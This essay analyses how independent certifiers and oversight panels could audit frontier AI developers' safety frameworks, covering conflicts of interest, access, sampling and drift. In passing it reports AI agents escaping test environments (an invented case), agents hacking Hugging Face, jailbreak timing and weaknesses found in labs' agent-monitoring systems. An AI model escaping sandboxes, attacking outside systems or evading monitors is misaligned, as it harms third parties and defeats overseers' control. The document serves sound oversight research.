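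SB 813 bans fees that depend on the result, so a contract can't promise a certifier an extra $1 million for a favourable report. But the ban doesn't stop a developer that dislikes a report from hiring another certifier the following year. A certifier with four equally large clients would then lose a quarter of its income, and it would know this without being told.

Evaluators who depend on AI companies for access can face the same pressure as those who depend on them for money. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, needs companies' permission to examine their systems. Rif Saurous, a METR employee, told a California Senate hearing in autumn 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. He said auditors want the companies to keep working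 with them. Paying evaluators from a central fund would not remove this pressure if companies could still refuse them access. Evaluators would also need a right of access, which Illinois gives its auditors.

Fathom defends the model on the grounds that it separates three jobs. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government sets the safety outcomes, licensed certifiers test for them, and companies build the systems. Companies opt in because they want a signal that customers trust and more legal certainty. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* stresses that the testing must be independent and that a vendor's checks on itself don't count.

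This is a good answer to the complaint that AI companies mark their own work, but a weaker one to the Institute, because a separate organisation may still depend on the company for its income. Fathom's supporters could reply that a certifier would risk its licence by being too lenient, and that the licence is worth more than any one client. That would be persuasive if the overseer regularly caught lenient certifiers, but Gujarat's auditors filed false reports despite the threat of losing their certificates.

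*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, points to a more promising reply by comparing verification to a crash test of the product rather than an audit of whether a company kept its promises. A second tester can repeat a well-designed crash test, so a certifier has less room to disguise leniency as judgement. AI testing is not yet that standardised, and certifiers could still choose easy tests. The comparison is also imperfect because the best-known American crash-test ratings come from a federal agency and an institute that insurers fund, not from testers that carmakers hire.

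### Insurance instead of certificates

The Institute's alternative gives insurers a larger role. It would require developers to buy liability insurance, so an insurer that overlooked a serious danger when assessing a developer would have to pay the resulting claims. A lenient certifier, by contrast, keeps its client and usually pays nothing when things go wrong. To limit its losses, an insurer could charge riskier developers more, insist on particular safeguards or refuse to cover a model.

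Insurance would work best for accidents that are serious but not ruinous. Suppose an insurer has $2 billion available for claims. A 1 per cent annual chance of a $2 billion accident would cost it an average of $20 million a year. A 1 per cent annual chance of a $200 billion accident would cost it the same, because it would go bankrupt after paying the first $2 billion. It would therefore gain nothing by making the developer prevent the larger disaster instead of the smaller one. Insurers also set prices mainly from past claims, and there have been few AI accidents.

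A government could reduce these problems by requiring very large reserves or having insurers pool their money. It would also have to stop a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary, since that would put nobody else's money at risk. Officials would need to check that the insurers were sound, so insurance would not remove the need for an overseer. Insurance could still be combined with certification. If the insurer hired the certifier, the certifier would be paid by a client that wanted to know about any problems it found.

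In June 2026 Anthropic published a policy framework that would require developers of advanced models to work with independent evaluators. Governments would fund the evaluators, or arrange pooled funding, so that they did not depend on any one developer. Evaluators would see a company's unredacted risk report and publish their own review of it, including any criticism that did not reveal confidential information. This goes well beyond what SB 813 requires, although a company that helps design such a system may also hope to influence it.

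### The November recommendations

On 18 September, nine days after signing the two bills, Newsom ordered the agency to speed up both timetables. He also asked for recommendations on stronger laws by 16 November, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026). Two years earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to have outside safety audits.

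Newsom's order raised the possibility of placing a certifier inside each frontier laboratory, according to Random Length News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Resident certifiers would see much more than occasional visitors, and companies would find it harder to prepare for inspections. But constant contact could make certifiers sympathetic to the people they work beside.

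Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on them, along with the former White House science official Alondra Nelson, the Stanford professor Rob Reich and the former technology executive Jason Goldman.

The experts proposed that the state set baseline standards for every AI company and require independent verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Length News. The September order had asked about checking safety frameworks against standards that a certifier considered adequate. Under the experts' plan, the state would set the baseline, so a certifier could not attract clients by accepting a weak one.

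Certifiers would need a state licence, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or technical expertise. CalMatters reports that the experts also said California should consider having officials assign evaluations to certifiers instead of letting companies hire them. This would answer the Institute's main objection, at least on the choice of certifier. It would also change Hadfield's original idea considerably, because private regulators could no longer compete for clients, though they might still compete for assignments if officials rewarded good work.

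The panel suggested funding CalCompute, a planned public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors. Companies would therefore still pay for their own evaluations. This need not compromise a certifier if the state sets the fee and assigns the work, but it would if companies could bargain over the price.

None of this is law. Legislators could introduce new bills when they returned on 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January. Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and on the power to shut down dangerous models, another of the recommendations. His statement, as CalMatters quoted it, did not mention assigning certifiers. Anthropic welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation but did not endorse every proposal.

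### Australia's direct regulator

On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would create a regulator to supervise frontier AI companies directly, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The same day, the government published the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website.

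To operate in Australia, a frontier company would have to secure its models, manage serious risks, publish a safety framework, report incidents quickly and allow independent evaluation. The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that did not comply, and Australia's AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise.

California's SB 813 is voluntary for developers, and the agency's strongest sanction falls on the certifier. The Australian regulator would deal with the developer directly, so it would not have to persuade a certifier to act first, and the developer could not avoid the regulator by switching to a more lenient certifier. Britain made a similar choice when it decided to move money-laundering supervision from the professional bodies to the Financial Conduct Authority.

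Direct regulation also has weaknesses. Australia would have to recruit specialists whom AI companies pay very well, and it has less influence over American developers than the US government does. If complying with its rules became too expensive, a company might delay or withhold a model there. The Australian government has not yet decided which companies the rules will cover, how large the penalties will be or when the regulator will start.

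Australia also has to decide what independent evaluation will involve, including how much access evaluators get to a company's models and secrets. If developers can choose and pay their evaluators, Australia will have the same conflict of interest as the American plans, though its regulator can punish a developer when an evaluation proves unreliable.

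## How a recognition panel could audit the certifiers of AI safety frameworks

No overseer has yet audited a certifier of AI safety frameworks, but an invented one can show what the work would involve.

Suppose six companies develop frontier AI models, and four of them are clients of a certifier called Marlow Assurance. Marlow checks whether each client follows its own safety framework and issues certificates that last a year. A recognition panel can read Marlow's files and must decide whether to renew Marlow's recognition. Marlow, its clients and all figures about them are fictional, but METR and the other evaluators mentioned alongside them are real.

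### Who appoints, who moves and who pays

The panel starts by examining how board members are appointed. An investment fund chooses two of Marlow's seven board members and also owns shares in Client A. Those two members leave the room when the board discusses Client A, but they help set the chief executive's pay. The panel gives Marlow six months to find another way of filling their seats.

Next, the panel looks at where Marlow's staff came from. The lead assessor for Client A worked there until five months ago and still owns shares in it, which are hard to sell because the company is private. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit. They also want cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and developers in either direction. But they accept that a long ban could leave too few qualified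 people, so they would let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical tasks on an audit that somebody else leads. On that basis, Marlow's assessor could help test Client A's model but not sign the company's certificate.

The panel could also check the work of assessors who leave to join a client. If three assessors had left Marlow for Client A in two years, the panel could read their last reports on Client A to see whether they had dropped criticisms that colleagues raised.

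Marlow earns $10 million a year, all from certificates. Client A pays $4 million, Client B $3 million, Client C $2 million and Client D $1 million. European audit law offers a yardstick. According to legalblog.ie's *Statutory audit of public-interest entities*, an auditor that gets more than 15 per cent of its income from one listed company, bank or insurer for three years running must tell that client's audit committee, so that the committee can consider whether the auditor is still independent. Crossing the threshold does not automatically lead to a ban.

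Three of Marlow's four clients are above the 15 per cent threshold, and Client A is far above it at 40 per cent. Charging all four the same would not fix this, because each would then supply 25 per cent of Marlow's income. A certifier needs at least seven clients to keep all of them at or below 15 per cent, and this market has only six developers. Brundage and colleagues foresee the problem and suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on other work. To get Client A's $4 million below 15 per cent, Marlow would need a total income of more than $26.7 million, at least $16.7 million of it from outside its present business.

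A panel should forbid certifiers to sell consulting to the developers they certify, because the extra fees would make certifiers more dependent on those clients. European law limits an auditor's fees for other permitted services to 70 per cent of the client's average audit fee. Under the same limit, Marlow, a certifier, could sell Client A $2.8 million of consulting, which would raise Client A's share of Marlow's income from 40 to 53 per cent.

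A panel that checks only how much a certifier depends on a client's fees can also miss a conflict of interest. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider that works inside the company with access to its internal systems. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will do the work. The fee from Anthropic is presumably a tiny part of Accenture's income, but the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A panel therefore needs to see all the money that passes between a certifier and its client.

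METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments. But it still depends on AI developers for access, and they also give it free use of their models. A panel could measure this kind of dependence by recording each time a developer delayed, narrowed or refused access, and whether a critical report had come shortly before.

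The panel can make Marlow publish the figures and have someone who did not work on the assessment check it before Marlow issues a certificate, as European law requires for audits of listed companies. These measures would not end Marlow's dependence on Client A. That would require someone other than the client to choose and pay the certifier.

### What a certifier may see and do

To judge Marlow's powers, the panel compares Marlow's contract with the access real evaluators have obtained. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators at the end of 2025 could usually only send a model questions and read its answers, often for a few weeks or less before release. METR had more access when it reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. It read the unredacted report and a draft of an internal review, received written answers to its questions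 and interviewed key employees (METR, 2025).

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi describes their terms, which are narrower than Anthropic's, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares two of these arrangements with Marlow's.

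| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Marlow at Client A (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could secretly work against the developer, and whether its safeguards would notice | Whether the company follows its framework |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Three people for six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | The finished model and documents that Client A picks |
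| Publication | No company veto; narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly | OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Client A must approve the report |

The publication clause is the worst fault in Marlow's contract. If Client A can block a critical report, the public will see only favourable ones. Anthropic keeps a similar right over evaluators, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, at the lowest of its three access levels. That may be tolerable for a small pilot, but a panel should not accept it in a certifier's contract.

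Another difficulty is that evaluators can't always report what employees tell them. Apollo may not publish anything based on talks with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip but also gives it some control over testimony against it.

Employees may not want to talk anyway. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, their former colleagues may now be more careful about talking to evaluators. The panel should require Marlow to interview employees privately, and should ask for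 proof that each client has told its staff in writing what they may say.

Marlow also needs a way to make unannounced checks. It tests the model that Client A supplies, but developers often change models after release, and Brundage and colleagues mention companies that secretly switch to weaker versions when demand is high. Marlow could rerun some of its tests on the public product through an ordinary customer account. If the results differed, it would need the right to inspect Client A's records to find out why.

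Marlow can refuse a certificate but can't suspend one. If Client A switched off a safeguard against cyberattacks in March, its certificate would stay valid until December. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to specify the model version and safeguards it covers, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when either changes materially. Experts don't yet agree which changes are material, so the panel would have to make Marlow define them in advance.

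Marlow's contract also forbids it to report anything it finds to the authorities. Under the European audit rules (EUR-Lex), an auditor that discovers a material breach of the laws governing a bank must promptly tell the bank's supervisor. If Marlow had a similar duty, it could not protect Client A by staying quiet, and Client A would have less reason to punish it for reporting.

### What evaluators have found

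Outsiders with good access have found faults that AI companies had missed or understated. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR thought the evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that were not detailed enough, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

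METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because METR's own tests and other evidence that appeared after the model's release supported it. A certifier that could only pass or fail the company would have had to hide either that the conclusion was sound or that Anthropic's case for it was weak. A certificate should therefore give separate verdicts on the conclusion and on the developer's evidence.

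A small team can find flaws in an AI developer's safeguards. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had done the same at OpenAI, with similar results. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was less critical, finding that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

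All these companies cooperated, and a company that wanted to mislead METR might have succeeded. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible, and they place METR's 2025 review at the lowest. The panel should stop Marlow from implying more certainty than its methods justify.

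### Checking the certificates

Marlow could have an independent board and strong powers and still do poor work. To find out whether it does, the panel needs to re-examine some of the developers that certifiers have passed. In a large market it could do this by random sampling.

Suppose certifiers have issued 40 certificates, 8 of them to developers that should have failed, and the panel re-examines 10 at random. The chance that all 10 are sound is 32/40 × 31/39 × … × 23/31, or about 8 per cent, so the panel has a 92 per cent chance of picking at least one faulty certificate. If there are only 6 certificates, 1 of them faulty, and the panel re-examines 2, the chance that both are sound is 5/6 × 4/5, or two in three, so the panel has a one in three chance of picking the faulty one.

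| | Large market | Small market |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | 40 | 6 |
| Faulty certificates | 8 (20%) | 1 (17%) |
| Certificates re-examined | 10 (25%) | 2 (33%) |
| Chance of picking at least one faulty certificate | 92% | 33% |
| Chance of detecting a fault, if the panel recognises 70% of the faulty certificates it examines | 81% | 23% |

Although the panel re-examines a larger share of the small market, it is still much more likely to miss the problem. If it examined two different developers each year, it would cover all six in three years, but by then the developers would have replaced the models. The certifiers could also work out which developers would be examined next.

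The panel can avoid this by re-examining all six certificates every year, but it still would not have a reliable error rate for each certifier. Suppose a careful certifier wrongly passes 5 per cent of developers and a careless one 25 per cent. If each has four clients, the careful certifier has an 81 per cent chance of making no mistakes in a year, and the careless one has a 32 per cent chance. The panel could therefore learn little from a clean record about which kind of certifier Marlow was.

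However, each certificate rests on many separate findings, which makes random sampling useful for checking the ordinary ones. If each of the six developers' frameworks contained 50 commitments, Marlow and its competitors would make 300 findings. If 15 of those were wrong and the panel rechecked 60 at random, it would have about a 97 per cent chance of picking at least one wrong finding. But a mistake about whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon matters more than 14 mistakes about paperwork, so the panel should recheck the few most important findings at every developer and sample the rest.

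The panel should also study how certifiers reach their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor with the same access repeat an audit, and measuring how often auditors who see the same evidence agree. The panel could give Marlow and a competitor identical files containing 20 planted faults. It would learn more about their skill this way than from four real certificates, although Marlow might take more care if it recognised the exercise.

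### How an AI certifier could drift

IPSO came to handle complaints one at a time because that was cheap, easy to count and acceptable to its members. An AI certifier could do the same with incident reports. Suppose Client B reports that its AI agents got out of their test environments 30 times in a year. Each time, its certifier, Marlow, confirms that the company has fixed the gap, then closes the report. Marlow never asks why the agents keep looking for gaps, although the cause may lie in how the company trains them.

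METR's approach to investigating incidents includes reading transcripts, interviewing staff and studying whether the model's training encouraged the behaviour. It had asked OpenAI to let it analyse internal incidents, giving as an example the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Under the November agreement, METR will instead focus on misbehaviour in one large training run. That work is valuable, but it doesn't replace an investigation into why incidents recur.

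A certifier can also drift from its purpose by checking only whether a developer kept its promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough. The paper covers only compliance reviews, and it gives good reasons for them. Staff tend to be more careful when they expect a review, and an outsider may notice lapses that the company has overlooked.

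A weak framework is the easiest for a developer to comply with. Suppose Client C has promised to test whether each model could help make a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if the model scores above 80 per cent. Its new model scores 74 per cent, so its certifier, Marlow, records full compliance. Yet the test is two years old, Client C chose the threshold itself, and it has made no promises about models that sabotage safety research. If Marlow never questions the framework itself, a developer can improve its results by promising less.

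Vague commitments cause a similar problem. Homewood and colleagues point out that in 2023 OpenAI called the risk thresholds in its first framework "speculative". They warn that a review can become box-ticking if almost any conduct would satisfy the commitment being reviewed. Marlow should list the commitments it could not test and ask the developer to rewrite them.

To judge whether a framework is adequate, Marlow also needs a standard to measure it against. If Marlow set that standard itself, a private company would be deciding how much danger the public should accept. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* (2024) summarises a report on AI certification that recommends leaving such decisions to governments. A legislature could set the acceptable level of risk, and Marlow could then assess whether Client C's framework would keep the risk below it.

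The panel could look for drift in Marlow's records. Each sign in the table can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign of drift | What the panel would measure | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Marlow waits for reports | Share of staff time spent on investigations that no incident report prompted | One serious incident took up everybody's time |
| It treats incidents separately | Share of incidents it compared with earlier ones | The incidents had nothing in common |
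| It accepts frameworks as they are | Number of weaknesses it found in frameworks, apart from breaches of them | Clients had just improved their frameworks |
| It relies on clients' tests | Share of tests that the client designed or chose | Only the client has the equipment |
| Its tests get old | Months since it last made each test harder | Models still fail the test |
| It softens its reports | Criticisms it removed after the client saw a draft | The client corrected a factual mistake |

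Suppose Marlow's staff spent 40 per cent of their time on investigations they started themselves in the first year, but only 8 per cent in the third. Suppose also that by then Marlow had stopped reporting weaknesses in frameworks, and boasted in its annual report that it closed 96 per cent of incident reports within 30 days. Any one of these changes might be harmless, but together they justify an inquiry. The panel would need to keep its measures the same from year to year, which OPBAS did not do. It would also need to read some of the investigations, because Marlow could otherwise improve its figures by opening pointless ones.

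### Too few experts, and secrets to protect

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. A recognition panel would compete with certifiers for them. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that the existing teams are large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said of METR's work at Anthropic, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents.

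A panel has a smaller job than the certifiers because it checks their work rather than assessing each company from scratch. If each re-examination took five specialists three months, six re-examinations would occupy seven or eight people full time for a year. Even a field of a few hundred specialists could supply that many. The panel could also train academics, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for auditors, and bring in accountants for questions about money and governance. The shortage of specialists is a better argument against having many competing certifiers, each of which would need its own, than against having a panel.

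Companies also worry about protecting their secrets, because every outsider with access to a model or a security plan is another person whom a thief could target. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The evaluator METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and tried to reach its internal data in May. It believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses.

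The panel can reduce the risk of leaks by reading the most sensitive files at the developer's offices without copying them. Homewood and colleagues recommend logging which files reviewers open and giving each person access only to what they need. A confidential review can still produce useful public results. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of AI agents inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies' requests did not cause METR to leave out anything important to its conclusions.

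Companies can also use secrecy to hide criticism. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible. A panel with access to the full report could decide such disputes, so the developer would have to persuade someone other than the certifier it pays that a passage was confidential.

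### Slow criteria and a false seal

Standards can take years to change, whereas AI models change within months. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report*, gave an example at a conference covered in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). In early 2025, testers at Britain's AI Security Institute needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards on many subjects. By February 2026 they needed seven to ten hours. A panel that required models to resist expert attack for one hour would have set a very demanding criterion in early 2025 but an easy one by February 2026.

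The panel can leave such numbers out of its criteria. It could require Marlow to revise its tests every six months and explain why they are hard enough, while the rules on appointments and fees stay the same for years. Brundage and colleagues similarly want lasting goals and flexible methods. Leaving out the numbers gives Marlow more discretion, so the panel needs staff who can recognise an easy test. A panel of generalists would probably accept whatever explanation Marlow gave.

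A certificate from a recognised certifier may also persuade people that a model is safe when nobody has shown that it is. Arthur Andersen, for example, received a clean review shortly before it collapsed. Two layers of approval can look like two independent checks even if the panel only read Marlow's policies.

It would help if each certificate stated what Marlow did not examine, how far it relied on the company's word and when the certificate expires. European law forbids auditors to use a public authority's name in a way that suggests the authority has endorsed their report, and the panel could impose a similar rule for its own name. But few customers will read the small print. If the panel has not rechecked Marlow's most important findings, it would do better to delay recognition than to rely on a disclaimer.

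### A panel or a direct regulator

Suppose Marlow discovers that Client A skipped a test it had promised to run, and Client A refuses to run it now. Marlow can deny Client A a certificate, and the panel can confirm that Marlow was right, but neither can stop Client A from releasing the model. If certificates are voluntary, Client A can drop Marlow. The panel could withdraw recognition from a certifier that gave in, but as with American colleges, much of the harm would fall on clients that had done nothing wrong. A direct regulator, such as the one Australia plans, could order Client A to run the test and fine it for refusing.

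A panel therefore works best where the law requires developers to get a certificate before doing something they want to do, such as releasing a model. But a state body still has to enforce that law.

The British government saved itself a great deal of inspection by overseeing professional bodies instead of their many members. With only six developers, most of that saving disappears. A panel that re-examined every certificate would know each developer nearly as well as a regulator would, but it could not act on that knowledge.

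Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight, partly for the usual reason of expertise and partly because they think splitting the work keeps any one institution from having too much power over AI. They propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American audit regulator, that could pay its staff more than a government can. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and several governments might appoint its board so that no single government controlled it. Some of the proposal's more than 40 authors work for evaluators that would gain business from it, but their points about pay and political control are fair. Neither point rules out a direct regulator, which could hire private certifiers to do the testing and keep the power to act on their findings.

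Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors bank regulators place permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison favours direct regulation, because bank inspectors work for an agency that can restrict what the bank does. METR can publish its criticism but can't make Anthropic change anything, and Anthropic agreed to the arrangement voluntarily.

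For a handful of frontier developers, a direct regulator would probably work better than a panel if it assigned the certifiers, read their full reports and could penalise the developers. It would also need better protection from political pressure than the American audit regulator has. If legislators will not create such a regulator, a panel that rechecked the most important findings at every developer would be much better than letting companies choose certifiers whom nobody examines. A panel would make more sense for the many companies that build products on frontier models. If hundreds of them needed certificates, a regulator could not easily inspect them all, but a panel could learn a good deal about their certifiers from a random sample.
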